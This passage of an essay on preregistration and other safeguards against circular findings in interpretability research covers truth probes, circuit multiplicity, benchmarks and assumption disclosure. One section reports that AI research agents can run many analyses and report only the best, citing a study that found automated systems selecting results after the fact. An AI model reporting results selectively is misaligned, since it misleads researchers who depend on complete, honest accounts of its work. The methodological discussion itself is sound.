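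All of this applies to the truth probe. The theory that a model represents truth does not imply a particular layer, a rank of one or an AUROC of 0.70 on chemistry. If the chemistry test fails, the researcher can say that the model represents truths about chemistry in some other way. But the theory leaves her many choices, and the plan stops her from making them after seeing the results. The plan can make her narrow claim about chemistry more credible without improving the theory. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes the related complaint that even if every finding in psychology were replicable, the findings might not add up to cumulative knowledge.

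Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) raise a more technical objection in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, arguing that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid statistical inference. An inference is valid if the calculation correctly accounts for how the researcher used the data. Selective inference, for example, can do this without a preregistered plan, and a preregistered analysis is still invalid if its assumptions are wrong.

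Committing to a test in advance does little to support a hypothesis if a rival hypothesis would pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found that both aligned perfectly with the network, through 159 mappings in total. A researcher who had committed to one algorithm, with perfect interchange accuracy as her test, would have passed, but so would a rival who had committed to the other algorithm. She would need to commit to a test on which the two algorithms make different predictions.

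The first half is less damaging, because readers cannot see how a researcher used her data. Suppose two researchers each report a probe with p < 0.05. One ran a single test with 80 per cent power, and the other ran 20 independent tests and reported the best. The first result is 0.80/0.05, or 16, times as likely if the effect is real than if it is absent. The second is only 1.00/0.64, or 1.6, times as likely. A reader who thinks either history equally probable has to combine them:

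(0.80 + 1.00) / (0.05 + 0.64) = 2.6

A researcher who runs only one test makes a valid inference whether or not she recorded her plan in advance. But without that record, her readers can't verify that she ran only one test, so they should treat her result as much weaker evidence than it is.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes the same point in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In her account, a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and the procedure would probably have exposed it if it were false. The single test would have exposed a false claim 95 per cent of the time, and the search over 20 tests only 36 per cent. Lakens argues in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019) that the purpose of preregistration is to let others judge how severe a test was. On this view, a plan does not itself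 make a test severe. If the truth researcher registers a prediction that her subspace's definition guarantees, the test still cannot fail, but the plan lets readers see that.

In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) add that researchers need the record for themselves. With hindsight, even people who mean to be honest easily mistake an explanation they found in the data for a prediction they made beforehand. Devezer and colleagues' argument requires researchers to know which of their choices depended on the data, but they may not know this.

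One objection to advance plans is that they discourage exploration. Many discoveries come from looking at data without a plan. Writing a plan takes time, and if readers distrust anything outside it, researchers will explore less. In *Registered report: Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 54 per cent of psychologists who had never preregistered worried about losing flexibility. Among those who had preregistered, 17 per cent reported that departing from a plan had made their study less credible.

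Researchers who commit to a plan can still explore, and Sion and Merin learned more from the exploratory work that followed their failed tests than from the tests themselves. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. This is somewhat reassuring, but the raters could judge only finished papers, and requiring plans might also keep researchers from starting some exploratory projects. A lab that required a registered plan for every probe would probably lose some of these projects. It would lose far fewer if it required plans only for the claims it intends to present as confirmed.

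### Public models, cheap reruns and AI agents

Because models are public, no record can prove that the truth researcher registered her plan before seeing her results. Nosek and colleagues allow plans that use existing data, but these depend on the researcher being honest about what she has seen.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that interpretability research needs fewer resources than work in many other fields. This helps newcomers and replicators, but it also makes failures easy to hide, because a researcher can delete the file from a failed probe and may leave no other trace. A failed clinical trial is harder to hide because it involved patients, staff and a budget.

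Even when a researcher genuinely plans every test in advance, she can leave the failures unreported. Suppose she registers 100 plans for probes of 100 concepts, and the model represents ten of them. With 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, she can expect eight true successes and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of her successes would be false. Readers who see only the 12 or 13 successes can't recognise the problem, because they don't know that she ran 100 tests, enough for chance alone to produce about five successes. She can prevent this by registering the full list of concepts as one programme and promising to report every result.

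A commitment is more convincing if the researcher cannot run the test alone. A colleague could write the chemistry statements and release them only after the researcher has stored the finished probe. The researcher could still test the probe on her own chemistry statements first, but she could not tune it to the colleague's statements, which decide the result. Waiting for a new model, as Thomas and colleagues did, is a stronger safeguard.

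AI research agents make these problems worse. If an agent runs 1,000 independent analyses on noise, the smallest p-value will typically be about 0.0007. A person who receives only the best result may not know that the other 999 exist. The agent may also have seen published results on the model it is studying during its own training, so its analysis plan may not be independent of them.

Little evidence so far shows how often research agents report selectively. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers. They looked for four faults, including selecting results after the fact, and found several failures of varying severity. They detected such faults far better with the systems' logs and code than with the finished papers alone.

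Those logs could give agents an advantage over people. Software can record every analysis an agent runs, while nobody can count how many plots a human researcher glanced at before choosing a layer. Readers could then count the agent's analyses and correct for them. But the record has to be complete, and someone other than the researcher should keep it. Otherwise, she could rerun the agent and submit only the log of its most successful run.

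### Other safeguards and what they catch

Several other practices address the same sources of circularity, and some of them work where a plan does not.

| Safeguard | Same data used to build and test | Result built into the definition | Choices made after seeing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance commitment | Only if the plan separates the data | No | Yes, if readers can trust the record |
| Independent replication | Yes, with new inputs | No, if the replicators keep the definition | Yes, if they keep the original analysis |
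| Models with planted ground truth | Yes, by showing how often the method finds something absent | Yes, if the method reports the property in a model without it | No |
| Benchmark with a private test set | Yes | Only if the scoring rule is independent of the method | Partly, because users cannot tune to the hidden inputs |
| Released activations | Others can repeat the test with a clean split | Others can calculate what the definition guarantees | Others can try different analyses |
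| Disclosed causal assumptions | No | Sometimes | No |
| Continuous review | If a reviewer looks for it | If a reviewer looks for it | If a reviewer looks for it |

Independent replication is the most general check on chance findings. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed the protocols in advance, and the samples were large enough to detect effects of the original size almost every time. Only 151 claims (55 per cent) replicated. The failures were hard to dismiss because the replications used new data and committed to a protocol in advance. In interpretability, new data alone may not be enough, because they do not remove definitional circularity.

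Testing a method on a network whose circuit is already known can expose that kind of error. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables in language models. One of its five models is a network they trained to implement a known circuit, so they can check directly which connections a method gets right. This test is less realistic, however, because a network forced to use a particular circuit may be easier to analyse than one that learned its own solution, and nobody knows the right answer for an ordinarily trained network.

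For the other models, Mueller and colleagues score a circuit by how much of the full model's behaviour it preserves:

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

Here m measures the model's preference between two answers, and the empty circuit has every component disabled. They calculate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections, and use the area under the resulting curve. This stops researchers from choosing the size at which a method looks best. They also fix in advance which alternative input supplies the replacement activations for each test item.

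Users of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues submit their circuits or subspaces for scoring on a private test set. In the task of identifying which of two people receives something, the private set uses names that do not appear in the public data. This prevents users from fitting their methods to the test items, but the scoring rule can still favour some methods. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search was the best method for locating variables, while sparse-autoencoder features were no better than single neurons. Some of that advantage is expected, because the benchmark scores variables by the same kind of intervention that distributed alignment search optimises. They also warn that researchers who keep studying the same tasks may improve only on those tasks, so they included two less-studied ones.

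Releasing activations makes it easier for others to check a probe. The last-token activations for 400 statements in a 32-layer model take up only about 100 megabytes. With these and the labels, a reader could repeat the split, shuffle the labels or try an unreported layer, all without running the model. Released activations would have helped with the published result that Noël did not test against random directions. But once the chemistry activations are public, nobody can use those statements as a locked test set again.

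Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers who make causal claims should state the assumptions behind those claims. Someone who patches a subspace, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. In the three-unit network described earlier, this assumption was false, but the patch still got a perfect score. A preregistered threshold for that score would not have helped, but writing down the assumption would have given a researcher a reason to test it. Lin and Liu ask for a numbered list of assumptions, a test or possible counterexample for each, and an explanation of how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

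Lin and Liu hand-picked ten prominent interpretability papers, and one person coded them. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. In eight, the researchers at least partly treated a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as if it established the causal claim. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers in a second audit had a dedicated section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has such a section, so the count would have been near zero in any case. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The logical case for disclosure does not depend on these counts, but as Lin and Liu acknowledge, researchers could satisfy the rule with stock phrases.

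Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later concluded that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Advance plans would not have prevented this, because each team could have kept to its own method and still reached the conclusion it did. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and partial or negative results that are too small for a paper, with links from each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Researchers could use it to report the failed plans that they now drop. The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues concede that it would be of little use unless many researchers took part.
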